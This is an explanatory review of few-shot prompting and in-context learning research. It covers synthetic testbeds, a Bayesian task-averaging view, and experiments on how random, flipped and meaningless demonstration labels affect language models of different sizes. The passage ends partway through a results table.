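# Testing synthetic models of in-context learning against the known behavior of few-shot prompting

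## What is few-shot prompting, and what would a small copy of it have to reproduce?

Few-shot prompting means getting a language model to do a task by showing it a few worked examples. The user writes the examples into the model's input, adds a new case without its answer, and lets the model continue the text. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the method at scale with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's input.

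Few-shot prompting works, but it behaves oddly. Wrong answers in the examples sometimes do little harm, while just reordering the examples can do a lot. Some researchers study learning from a prompt in small models trained on artificial data. One way to test whether those models resemble large ones is to check whether they show the same oddities.

### One prompt, written out

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence:

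$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token, and the bar means "given". Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in a large corpus. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, most of them from the web. The objective does not explicitly require the model to learn from examples.

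The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this one for sentiment classification, the task of sorting reviews into favorable and unfavorable:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, an input with its label. A prompt with k demonstrations is called a k-shot prompt, so this one is a two-shot prompt. The last line contains the query, the input that still needs a label.

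The experimenter determines the model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the label words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 as the next token and "Negative" 0.10. The answer counts as Positive, even though the remaining 0.60 went to words that are not labels. Brown and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions in much the same way. For most of these tasks they compared probability per token, so that a long answer was not penalized for its length. For two-way classification they used meaningful label words, such as "True" and "False", instead of 0 and 1.

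That choice has consequences. "Positive" is an ordinary English word, and pretraining has already tied it to words like "amazing". The semantic prior is whatever the model already associates with an input and a label word before any demonstration appears. In the prompt above, the semantic prior and the demonstrations favor the same answer, so a correct response does not reveal which of them produced it. Experimenters pull the two apart by tampering with the labels:

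- Random labels come from a draw over the label set, so some of them are right by chance.
- Flipped labels are consistently exchanged, with every favorable review marked Negative.
- Unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", are consistent but have no meaning for the task.

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from material in its prompt. Despite the word "learning", Brown and colleagues meant their terms to be neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from pretraining. Much of the later research is about this question.

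### Why researchers train small models on artificial data

Finding out which property of the training data produces in-context learning would require repeating pretraining many times, which is too expensive with large models. GPT-3's developers, for example, tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining the model even once cost too much, so they estimated the effect of the overlap afterwards.

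A testbed is an artificial data source together with the models that researchers train on it from scratch. The experimenter wrote the pretraining distribution, so they can change it and train a new model, which isn't feasible with the web and GPT-3. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, on images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query image. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the query's character class appeared three times among the eight pairs. Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened the model's recall of labels from training.

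Testbeds also let experimenters choose training tasks and test tasks separately. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified model of regression and found that training on the test distribution of tasks does not always give the best test performance. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, varied how often extreme tasks occur. More frequent extreme tasks made it easier to identify the right task when test conditions shifted, but hurt generalization when training data were scarce.

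These stylized settings give researchers a lot of control, but it is unclear whether insights from them carry over to pretrained language models. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) lists this as an open question.

### From number pairs to artificial corpora

Testbeds differ in how much of the structure of real text they keep, and it helps to picture them along a line.

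Regression is among the simplest synthetic tasks. In a 2022 design by Garg and colleagues, each sequence lists inputs $x$ with their values $f(x)$ for a new function $f$, and the model has to predict the value for one more input. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that when the functions are linear, the trained transformer computes the least-squares solution, the standard statistical fit. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced the numbers with strings of bits and the functions with logical rules. Their transformers learned simple "and" rules perfectly but stayed near chance on parity, where the model must determine whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones.

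The next testbed is Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, or on the last few. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new chain for every sequence, and their transformers learned to predict the next symbol from counts of which symbols had followed which earlier in the sequence. Formal languages add rules for whole strings, such as those of a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) lists random finite automata among the testbeds in use.

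Corpora with latent topics have a hidden variable that governs an entire document. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a very small one, with 100 words in ten topics, where each word of a training sequence comes from the sequence's key topic with probability 0.55. GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset), an artificial corpus drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, is another example. Corpora generated by a grammar add syntactic roles and nested phrases. Collections such as TinyStories, which consists of simple English stories written by a large language model, are already close to ordinary pretraining data.

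An intermediate testbed keeps some structure of real text, such as latent topics, grammar, label meanings or uneven word frequencies, but is far smaller than a language corpus. The boundary of this category is not sharp. For example, the character sequences of Chan and colleagues contain no words, but some of them have uneven class frequencies, which makes them closer to English in that respect than most Markov chains are.

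### Prediction as an average over tasks

One description covers the whole range. Suppose that each pretraining sequence comes from some hidden task, or topic, or function. A prompt then carries evidence about which task is in play, and the best possible prediction averages over the candidates:

$$p(y\mid D_k,x)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}p(y\mid x,D_k,\theta)\;p(\theta\mid D_k,x)$$

In this formula $x$ is the query and $y$ a possible label for it. $D_k$ stands for the k demonstrations, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_k,y_k)$. $\theta$ is one task, and $\Theta$ is the set of all tasks that the pretraining distribution contains. The first factor on the right is the probability of label $y$ if $\theta$ is the task. The second is the posterior probability of $\theta$, meaning its probability once the prompt is taken into account. Where tasks vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and that is how Xie,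 Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wrote it. Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D_k,x)\;\propto\;p(D_k,x\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)$$

Here $\propto$ means "proportional to", the prior $p(\theta)$ is how common the task is in pretraining, and $p(D_k,x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of this prompt given the task.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. There are two possible tasks, ordinary sentiment labeling with a prior of 0.99 and reversed labeling with a prior of 0.01. Each review has its correct label nine times in ten under the ordinary task and one time in ten under the reversed task, and the reviews themselves are equally likely under both. Each flipped demonstration then multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine. After two, the reversed task has a posterior of 0.45, and the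 model still labels "Amazing" Positive with probability 0.54. After three, the posterior is 0.88 and the probability of Positive drops to about 0.20. If the reversed task's prior is one in ten thousand, it takes five flipped demonstrations for Negative to become the more likely label. So whether a model of this kind follows flipped labels depends on how rare such reversals were in its training data. Random labels tend to cancel out, because one correct and one flipped demonstration together leave the odds unchanged.

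The order of the demonstrations does not matter in this example because the evidence is a product, and its factors can be multiplied in any order. Order can matter when neighboring demonstrations affect each other's probability, as neighboring sentences do in running text.

A network can do all this without carrying out Bayes' rule step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "amortized", meaning that training works out a rule once, which takes a lot of computation, and the network reuses it on every prompt. It is less clear how well the formula should fit a real language model, because it describes the best predictor for sequences from the pretraining distribution, and few-shot prompts are unusual text. Xie and colleagues point out that biographies tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a prompt of name-nationality pairs jumps from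 one person's nationality to another person's name. They proved that the prediction can still be right in the limit of many demonstrations, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the task than the odd transitions destroy.

Another question is which tasks belong in $\Theta$. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. A "memorizing" predictor averages only over the tasks that occurred in training, while a "generalizing" predictor averages over the wider distribution from which those tasks came. The transformers moved from memorizing toward generalizing as the number of training tasks grew. With an intermediate number of tasks, they drifted back to memorizing as training went on.

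### Recognizing a task, learning a task, and recalling an answer

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two ways in which demonstrations can help. Task recognition means using them to identify a task already learned in pretraining. For example, a few film reviews labeled "Positive" and "Negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, regardless of which label goes with which review. Pan and colleagues define pure task recognition as prediction that depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on how they are paired. Task learning means acquiring the input-label mapping from the demonstrations themselves, which requires the pairing. Random labels therefore leave only task recognition. Unrelated labels test task learning when the prompt gives no other hint of the task.

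Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In the two-task example above, the switch to the reversed task looks like recognition because that task was on the list from the start. But the switch depends entirely on how inputs are paired with labels, so by the formal criterion it is task learning. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that a model that copes with unrelated labels may be mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. It seems safest to use the two terms for patterns of behavior and leave the mechanism open.

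In-weight learning means answering from associations that training stored in the weights, without using the demonstrations. Chan and colleagues measured it with sequences in which the query's class never appeared among the eight pairs, so the model could get the label only from its weights. To measure in-context learning, they used two character classes that the model had never seen, randomly labeled them 0 and 1, and showed four examples of each. Most of their training distributions produced one ability at the expense of the other. The two coexisted when class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, with a skew roughly like that of word frequencies in natural languages. Large language models have both abilities, so a testbed with only one of them cannot show what happens when stored associations and the prompt disagree.

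### What counts as a test

A signature is a measurable regularity in how real language models respond to few-shot prompts. The candidates are these:

- Random labels often cost little accuracy.
- Models follow flipped labels only under some conditions, and the same goes for learning unrelated labels.
- Answers change with the order and the formatting of the demonstrations.
- Answers tilt toward the label most frequent in the demonstrations (majority-label bias), toward labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and toward words that were frequent in pretraining (common-token bias).
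- The in-context learning curve, which plots accuracy or the probability of the right answer against the number of demonstrations, has a characteristic shape.

A signature has to meet three requirements to be useful as a criterion for testbeds. The first is that it must be measurable in both systems, and many testbeds lack the parts needed to produce it. In a regression testbed that draws a fresh function for every sequence, no output value has a meaning that a false label could contradict, so flipped labels cannot conflict with a semantic prior. Common-token bias needs a training corpus in which some answer tokens are more frequent than others.

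The behavior a small copy is meant to reproduce must also be stable in real models. Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels was small in small models and wider in large ones, given enough demonstrations. "Random labels do little harm" is therefore a poor target unless the model size is specified, and the growth of the gap with model size may be a better one.

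Finally, a criterion is useful only if some testbeds fail it. Accuracy that rises with the number of demonstrations is a weak criterion because almost anything that learns will pass. In the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, matched the transformer's perfect score on "and" rules. Sensitivity to order is a more demanding criterion. In the urn testbed of Wurgaft and colleagues, the ideal predictors use only the number of balls of each type drawn so far, so a transformer that matched either of them exactly would have no recency bias and would fail.

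## How much does it matter whether the labels in the prompt are correct?

The idea that labels hardly matter comes from one experiment. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 demonstrations and either kept the correct labels or replaced each with one drawn at random from the label set. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

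Min and colleagues count 12 models because they scored each of the six models in two ways. Direct scoring compares the probabilities of the labels after the input, as in the sentiment prompt above. Channel scoring compares the probabilities of the input text after each label. Two details weaken the result. GPT-3 and the next largest model were tested on only six of the datasets, so there is less evidence for large models. And with direct scoring, three of the smaller models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, so incorrect labels could not have lowered their accuracy much there.

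To find out what the demonstrations contribute, Min and colleagues changed one part of them at a time on nine of the datasets. When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from a news corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring but by at most 2 with channel scoring, where the model never has to produce a label. Showing only the inputs or only the labels worked about as well as showing no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how the pairs are laid out, while the link between input and label comes from pretraining.

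They also cautioned that correct labels may matter more in synthetic tasks with a narrower range of inputs than in real language tasks.

### Random labels are not flipped labels

Randomizing the labels corrupts a prompt less when the task has fewer classes. In a two-class task, a random label is right half the time. A prompt with 16 random labels therefore contains eight correct ones on average, and in about 40% of such prompts most of the labels are correct. In a six-class task, a random label is right only one time in six.

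Flipped labels, by contrast, follow the opposite rule. Labels can be flipped in several ways when there are more than two classes. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines flipping as permuting the label set. In natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment".

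Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to zero. At zero, every label in a two-class task is flipped. In tasks with more classes, they picked each wrong label at random from the remaining ones, so the wrong labels followed no consistent rule. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification, using only wrong labels lowered its score by nearly 10 points, although it still did better than with no demonstrations.

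### One slope per dataset

Yoo, Kim and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). Their main objection was to averaging over datasets, and they proposed a measure that can be computed for each dataset separately. It comes from fitting a straight line to accuracy at different shares of correct labels:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is accuracy in percent, $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with the correct label, and the slope $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity. A slope of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that the experimenter corrupts.

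The table gives some of their accuracies for GPT-J with 16 demonstrations and direct scoring. Each slope is calculated from the five accuracies in its row. "Shuffled" means the prompt keeps the correct labels but puts them in random order, so the label frequencies do not change.

| Dataset | 0% correct | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Slope | Shuffled | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
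| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49.40 | 61.67 | 59.43 | 75.83 | 90.25 | 0.38 | 64.04 | 75.46 |
| TREC (question types) | 17.92 | 30.20 | 39.00 | 46.88 | 49.24 | 0.32 | 30.44 | 21.60 |
| WNLI (inference) | 48.45 | 47.61 | 44.23 | 46.20 | 46.76 | −0.02 | 49.58 | 56.34 |
| hate_speech18 (hate speech) | 13.96 | 27.09 | 46.66 | 73.83 | 80.48 | 0.72 | 87.69 | 89.49 |

For SST-2, the fitted line rises by about 38 points from all labels wrong to all labels right. The five values of $s$ deviate from their mean by −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50. Multiplying each accuracy by the corresponding deviation and adding the products gives 50 × (90.25 − 49.40) + 25 × (75.83 − 61.67) = 2,396.5. Dividing this by the sum of the squared deviations, 6,250, gives a slope of 0.38. The individual accuracies are noisy because each is an average over only five draws of demonstrations.

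Across all 17 of their classification datasets, Yoo and colleagues report an average slope of up to 0.309, but single datasets range from slightly below zero to 0.815, so the average is a poor guide to individual datasets. Min and colleagues had already found the same spread in their data, where the loss from random labels reached nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

GPT-J's slope on WNLI was near zero, but the model scored below 50% on this two-class task even with correct labels, so the slope shows only that it could not do the task. Yoo and colleagues found that models generally struggled to classify meaningfully on datasets where the slope was below 0.1. Including such datasets in an average understates how much correct labels matter.

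A steep slope can also overstate how much the correct pairing of inputs and labels matters. On the hate speech data, accuracy was higher when the labels were shuffled, which broke the pairing, than when they were correct. Most posts in that dataset have the same label, and corrupting labels changes how often each one appears in the prompt. Much of the slope of 0.72 probably reflects this shift in frequencies. On SST-2, by contrast, shuffling lowered accuracy by 26 points. To check for this problem, Yoo and colleagues reran their imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope on those datasets was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

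The measured effect of label correctness also depends on the metric. Min and colleagues scored classification by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, while Yoo and colleagues mainly used accuracy. For GPT-J on the hate speech data, going from correct to random labels lowers accuracy by 16 points but macro-F1 by only 4. Channel scoring, more detailed task descriptions and the calibration method of Zhao and colleagues, which corrects a model's bias toward particular answers, all lowered the slope, while more demonstrations raised it.

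Yoo and colleagues added a ratio that compares the damage from random labels with the benefit of demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

GLER stands for ground-truth label effect ratio, and $y_{\text{none}}$ is accuracy without demonstrations. A value of zero means that random labels work as well as correct ones, and a value of one means that random labels remove the whole benefit of demonstrations. GPT-J scored 53.58 on SST-2 with random labels, which gives a ratio of 36.67 / 14.79, or about 2.5, so random-label demonstrations were much worse than none. Yoo and colleagues cap the ratio at one, so it cannot show how much worse than no demonstrations random labels are.

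### Probabilities change before accuracy does

Accuracy can miss large changes in a model's confidence. If the probability of the right label in a two-class task drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the model's answer stays the same. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured log likelihood, which is the logarithm of that probability, and entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the labels.

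They did this at every number of demonstrations up to the limit of the model's input. This takes less computation than it might seem, because a language model outputs next-token probabilities at every position of the prompt. A single pass over a long prompt therefore predicts each demonstration's label given the demonstrations before it.

The experiments tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood significantly, and the drop grew with longer prompts. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest and most capable of the models, showed a drop on all nine tasks, ranging from 0.04 to 0.80. Its drop on SST-2 was 0.51 in natural log units, so the typical probability of the right label fell to about 60% of what it had been. On the same task, only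 one of the four Falcon models showed a sizable drop in accuracy. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, in some cases falling to the level of guessing.

The Bayesian average over tasks shows how this can happen. A variant of the earlier two-task example replaces the reversed task with one in which the labels are coin flips. Ordinary sentiment still has a prior of 0.99 and nine correct labels in ten. A pair of demonstrations with one right and one wrong label has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under ordinary sentiment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under coin flips, so each such pair multiplies the odds of coin flips by about 2.8. After four demonstrations, half of them wrong, the model still gives the right label a probability of 0.87. After 16, coin flips have a posterior of 0.97 and the right label has a probability of only 0.51. The right label is still the more likely answer, so accuracy has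 not changed. But a real model's estimates vary from query to query, so by then many of them would fall below one half, and those answers would be wrong.

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities, they used only 16 demonstrations in most experiments, only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and performance on some of their tasks may have been close to guessing. The point about the number of demonstrations is not entirely settled, because Min and colleagues did vary it for two of their set-ups, and apart from one noisy value the gap stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. However, one of those set-ups used a model with extra training on in-context tasks, and both measured scores rather than probabilities.

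Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models can use labels that pretraining could not have supplied. They gave the models private messages between two members of the team and asked which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, which required using the pairing of messages and names in the prompt. Associations from pretraining still affected predictions, however. When labels were flipped, predictions remained less certain than with correct labels, even in the longest prompts.

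### Separating recognition from learning

Pan and colleagues used their distinction between task recognition and task learning to explain the mixed results. They compared correct, random and unrelated labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The unrelated labels were digits, letters or symbols, and the prompts that used them did not describe the task. Because even "0" was somewhat associated with "negative", they drew a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt.

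With random labels, which allow only task recognition, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models and prompts grew. Even the smallest models beat chance. With eight demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance and the OPT model of the same size about 5. With unrelated labels, small models gained little from more demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with unrelated labels as with correct natural ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but remained less accurate with unrelated labels than with natural ones. Accuracy with unrelated labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, which is harder.

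This accounts for much of the disagreement. Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations, where accuracy comes mainly from recognizing the task. It does not explain every result, since some of Kossen and colleagues' models lost accuracy with random labels in long prompts. Pan and colleagues stopped at 32 demonstrations, and accuracy that stays flat up to that point may still fall with more.

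There is little doubt that labels can matter more in larger models, but the evidence does not show a smooth increase with size. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared all-correct with all-wrong labels on six datasets. The gap in macro-F1 was 8.5 points for GPT2-Large (774 million parameters), 6.5 for the larger GPT2-XL, and 17.9 for GPT-J, the largest of the three. Yoo and colleagues found that the slope rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then leveled off, although they ran GPT-3 only once.

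Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on the same 16 examples. Wrong labels usually hurt performance more in fine-tuning than in prompting. GPT-J's performance, for example, fell by 19.4 points with fine-tuning and 17.9 points with prompting. So even where labels matter a good deal, models may be somewhat more robust to wrong labels in a prompt than in training.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

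There are few recent tests, and none discussed here covers a frontier model. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, two models that take audio as well as text. Shuffling the labels among the audio clips did not change how often the models answered in the required format. The study concludes that these models mostly use demonstrations to establish the set of labels and the format, not which label goes with which clip. That agrees with Min and colleagues. However, a model can follow the format without seeing correct labels, so only the study's accuracy and error measurements are evidence about whether the pairing of clips and labels matters.

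Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, studied the detection of illicit promotion, such as advertisements for drugs or gambling, in search results and on Twitter. Their label experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model from 2023. With 32 unlabeled demonstrations, the model did worse than with no demonstrations. It marked 42% of harmless texts as illicit, against 8% when the demonstrations had labels. This confirms Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations need labels, but it does not test whether the labels need to be correct.

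Wu and colleagues compared the original label words with abstract labels such as 0 and 1. In the two-class task, the original labels, "benign" and "illicit", worked best with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but abstract labels did about as well or slightly better with 32 or more. In the 13-class task, the original labels stayed well ahead at every number of demonstrations. The shift from prior associations to the mapping in the prompt therefore appeared only in the easier task, much as Pan and colleagues had found a steeper rise for sentiment.

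How an experimenter chooses demonstrations can also affect the result. Many applications search for examples that resemble the query. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) compares language models in this setting with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns the label most common among the most similar examples. This classifier needs correct labels, so if wrong labels hurt a language model in the same setting, the model may have been copying from the closest example. Randomly chosen demonstrations are therefore a better basis for comparison with testbeds.

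### A version that a testbed can be scored on

Most of the evidence suggests that, on familiar tasks, models given a few demonstrations with random labels still answer better than chance, but that the random labels lower the probability of the right answer, and lower it more as the number of demonstrations grows. This is a narrower claim than "random labels barely hurt."

The loss can be written as a score. Let $C$ be the number of classes and $n$ the number of test queries $x_i$ with right labels $y_i$. $D_k$ is a set of k demonstrations with correct labels, and $\tilde D_k$ contains the same inputs with labels drawn at random at their usual frequencies. Then

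$$G_k=\frac{1}{n\ln C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p(y_i\mid D_k,x_i)-\ln p(y_i\mid \tilde D_k,x_i)\right]$$

Dividing by $\ln C$ makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. A score of one equals the gap between certainty about the right label and uniform guessing. The values Kossen and colleagues report for their longest prompts give a $G_k$ on SST-2 of 0.74 for LLaMA-2-70B and 0.29 for Falcon-7B. On AG News, a topic classification task with four classes, $G_k$ is 0.58 and 0.22, respectively. Because models differ this much, a testbed should match the direction of the effect rather than a particular number.

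A testbed would pass if its models beat chance with random labels at small $k$, and if $G_k$ is positive and rises with $k$. The slope $\beta_1$ can serve as a second score if the prompts have balanced labels and the model can do the task when the labels are correct. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the labels would fail because its $G_k$ would be zero at every $k$. A model with no information about the task beyond the prompt would also fail, because random labels would leave it at chance.

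## When does a model follow flipped or meaningless labels?

Flipped labels give a prompt a clear rule that contradicts the semantic prior, so the model's answers show which of the two carries more weight. Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran the best-known version of this test on five families of models:

- GPT-3, in four sizes that probably correspond to 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters
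- InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models, whose sizes are not public
- Codex, OpenAI's models for code, also of unknown size
- PaLM, a Google model with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters
- Flan-PaLM, the same three PaLM models after extra training on tasks phrased as instructions

Wei and colleagues flipped a share of the labels, chosen at random and ranging from none to all, on six two-class datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and pairs of duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in total, twice as many as Min and colleagues mostly used. The prompts listed inputs and outputs without describing the task, and each dataset had 100 test queries.

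### Why a score below chance means the model follows the flip

Wei and colleagues flipped the labels only in the demonstrations and scored the model's answers against the correct labels. In a two-class task, a model that guesses scores about 50%, and a model that ignores the flipped labels scores higher. Conflicting evidence may confuse a model, but that would only push its score toward 50%. To score far below 50%, a model has to tell the classes apart and give the opposite label. A model that scores 80% with correct labels would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

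The share of reversed answers can be estimated from two accuracies. Let $A_k(0)$ be accuracy with k correctly labeled demonstrations and $A_k(1)$ accuracy with all k labels flipped. If the model reverses a share $R_k$ of its usual answers, regardless of whether they were right, then

$$A_k(1)=(1-R_k)\,A_k(0)+R_k\,\bigl(1-A_k(0)\bigr),\qquad R_k=\frac{A_k(0)-A_k(1)}{2A_k(0)-1}$$

An $R_k$ of zero means the flipped labels had no effect, and an $R_k$ of one means complete reversal. Accuracy drops below 50% when $R_k$ exceeds one half. The estimate is useless when $A_k(0)$ is close to 50%, because the model then has no real answers to reverse. Invalid outputs can also distort it. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes tried to answer a question instead of labeling it, and such an output counts as wrong even though the model didn't follow the flipped labels.

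### What Wei and colleagues found

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. That gives an $R_k$ of about 0.84. In a blog post about the paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and Zhou (2023) attribute nearly the same drop to code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model. The lowest accuracy among the PaLM models was 31%, while Flan-PaLM never fell below chance.

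Wei and colleagues plot the small models' accuracy but don't give exact numbers. They describe the curves as relatively flat and often still above chance when every label was flipped. GPT-3 was in between, since flipped labels could push its accuracy down to chance but not clearly below it, even at 175 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale. However, they count all the GPT-3 models as "small" because these models behave alike, even though the largest has nearly three times as many parameters as PaLM-62B. Defining size by behavior makes the conclusion partly circular. The largest GPT-3 model also performed at chance on two of the datasets even with correct labels, so those datasets could not show whether it followed flipped labels.

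SUBJ, the task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, was an exception in the other direction. Flipped labels lowered accuracy for every model in every family, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Pretraining may tie the words "subjective" and "objective" to particular sentences only weakly, so a few demonstrations can outweigh the prior. The results with meaningless labels fit this idea. Even small models could learn to sort both SUBJ sentences and film reviews under such labels, but they mostly did not follow flipped labels on film reviews, where the prior is presumably stronger.

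### Labels without meaning

For the unrelated-label test, Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with "Foo" and "Bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost very little. The largest GPT-3 model was again an exception, because on many tasks it lost more than any smaller model in its family.

Only the largest models succeeded on some tasks. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance on textual entailment, while PaLM-540B was well above it. On hate speech, PaLM's accuracy jumped at a smaller scale, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both tasks, while code-davinci-002 exceeded 80% accuracy.

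The choice of labels made little difference to code-davinci-002. Digits, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "Foo" and "Bar", and reversing which digit went with which class usually did little harm. But the inputs had to make sense. When Wei and colleagues replaced every input word with another word from the prompt, even the largest models fell to chance on almost all datasets.

Models almost always learned meaningless labels more easily than they followed flipped ones. The difference was largest in medium-sized models, reaching 74 points on film reviews for the InstructGPT model text-curie-001. That model could evidently learn a new mapping from demonstrations, so its failure with flipped labels must have come from its prior. Neither test alone would show this. A model that fails both may simply be unable to learn the mapping.

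### Linear classification in a prompt

Wei and colleagues also removed language from the inputs. For each prompt, they drew a list of coefficients and a threshold, then labeled each list of whole numbers by whether its weighted sum exceeded the threshold. They gave the model only the lists of numbers and their labels. For example, with coefficients 2 and 1 and a threshold of 500, the pair (250, 100) has a sum of 600 and gets one label, while (100, 200) has a sum of 400 and gets the other.

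With 16 numbers per list, code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model, scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller Codex models scored at most 9 points above. code-davinci-002 still succeeded with 64 numbers per list. Size made little difference in the PaLM family, where all three models handled lists of eight numbers, the longest that fit in their prompts. No model beat a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm.

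This is close to the regression testbeds described earlier, except that the models learned from text. It also weakens the case for parameter count as the explanation. Wei and colleagues themselves inferred that something other than size must account for the Codex result.

### Can small models flip their labels?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* claims that small models cannot follow flipped labels. It tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks: two each for sentiment, natural language inference and paraphrase detection, and one each for hate speech and news topics. Prompts had one, two, four or eight demonstrations in total. They opened with an instruction, such as to classify the review as POS or NEG, which favors the ordinary meaning of the labels.

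The study's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task. But the study counts a prediction as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. These labels always differ, so no prediction can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed every flip.

The study's accuracies are more informative. The table gives those for SST-2, the film-review dataset, with $R_8$ calculated from the two eight-shot accuracies.

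| Model | Flipped, k=1 | k=2 | k=4 | k=8 | Correct, k=8 | $R_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (instruct) | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 84.2 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (instruct) | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 90.7 | 0.43 |
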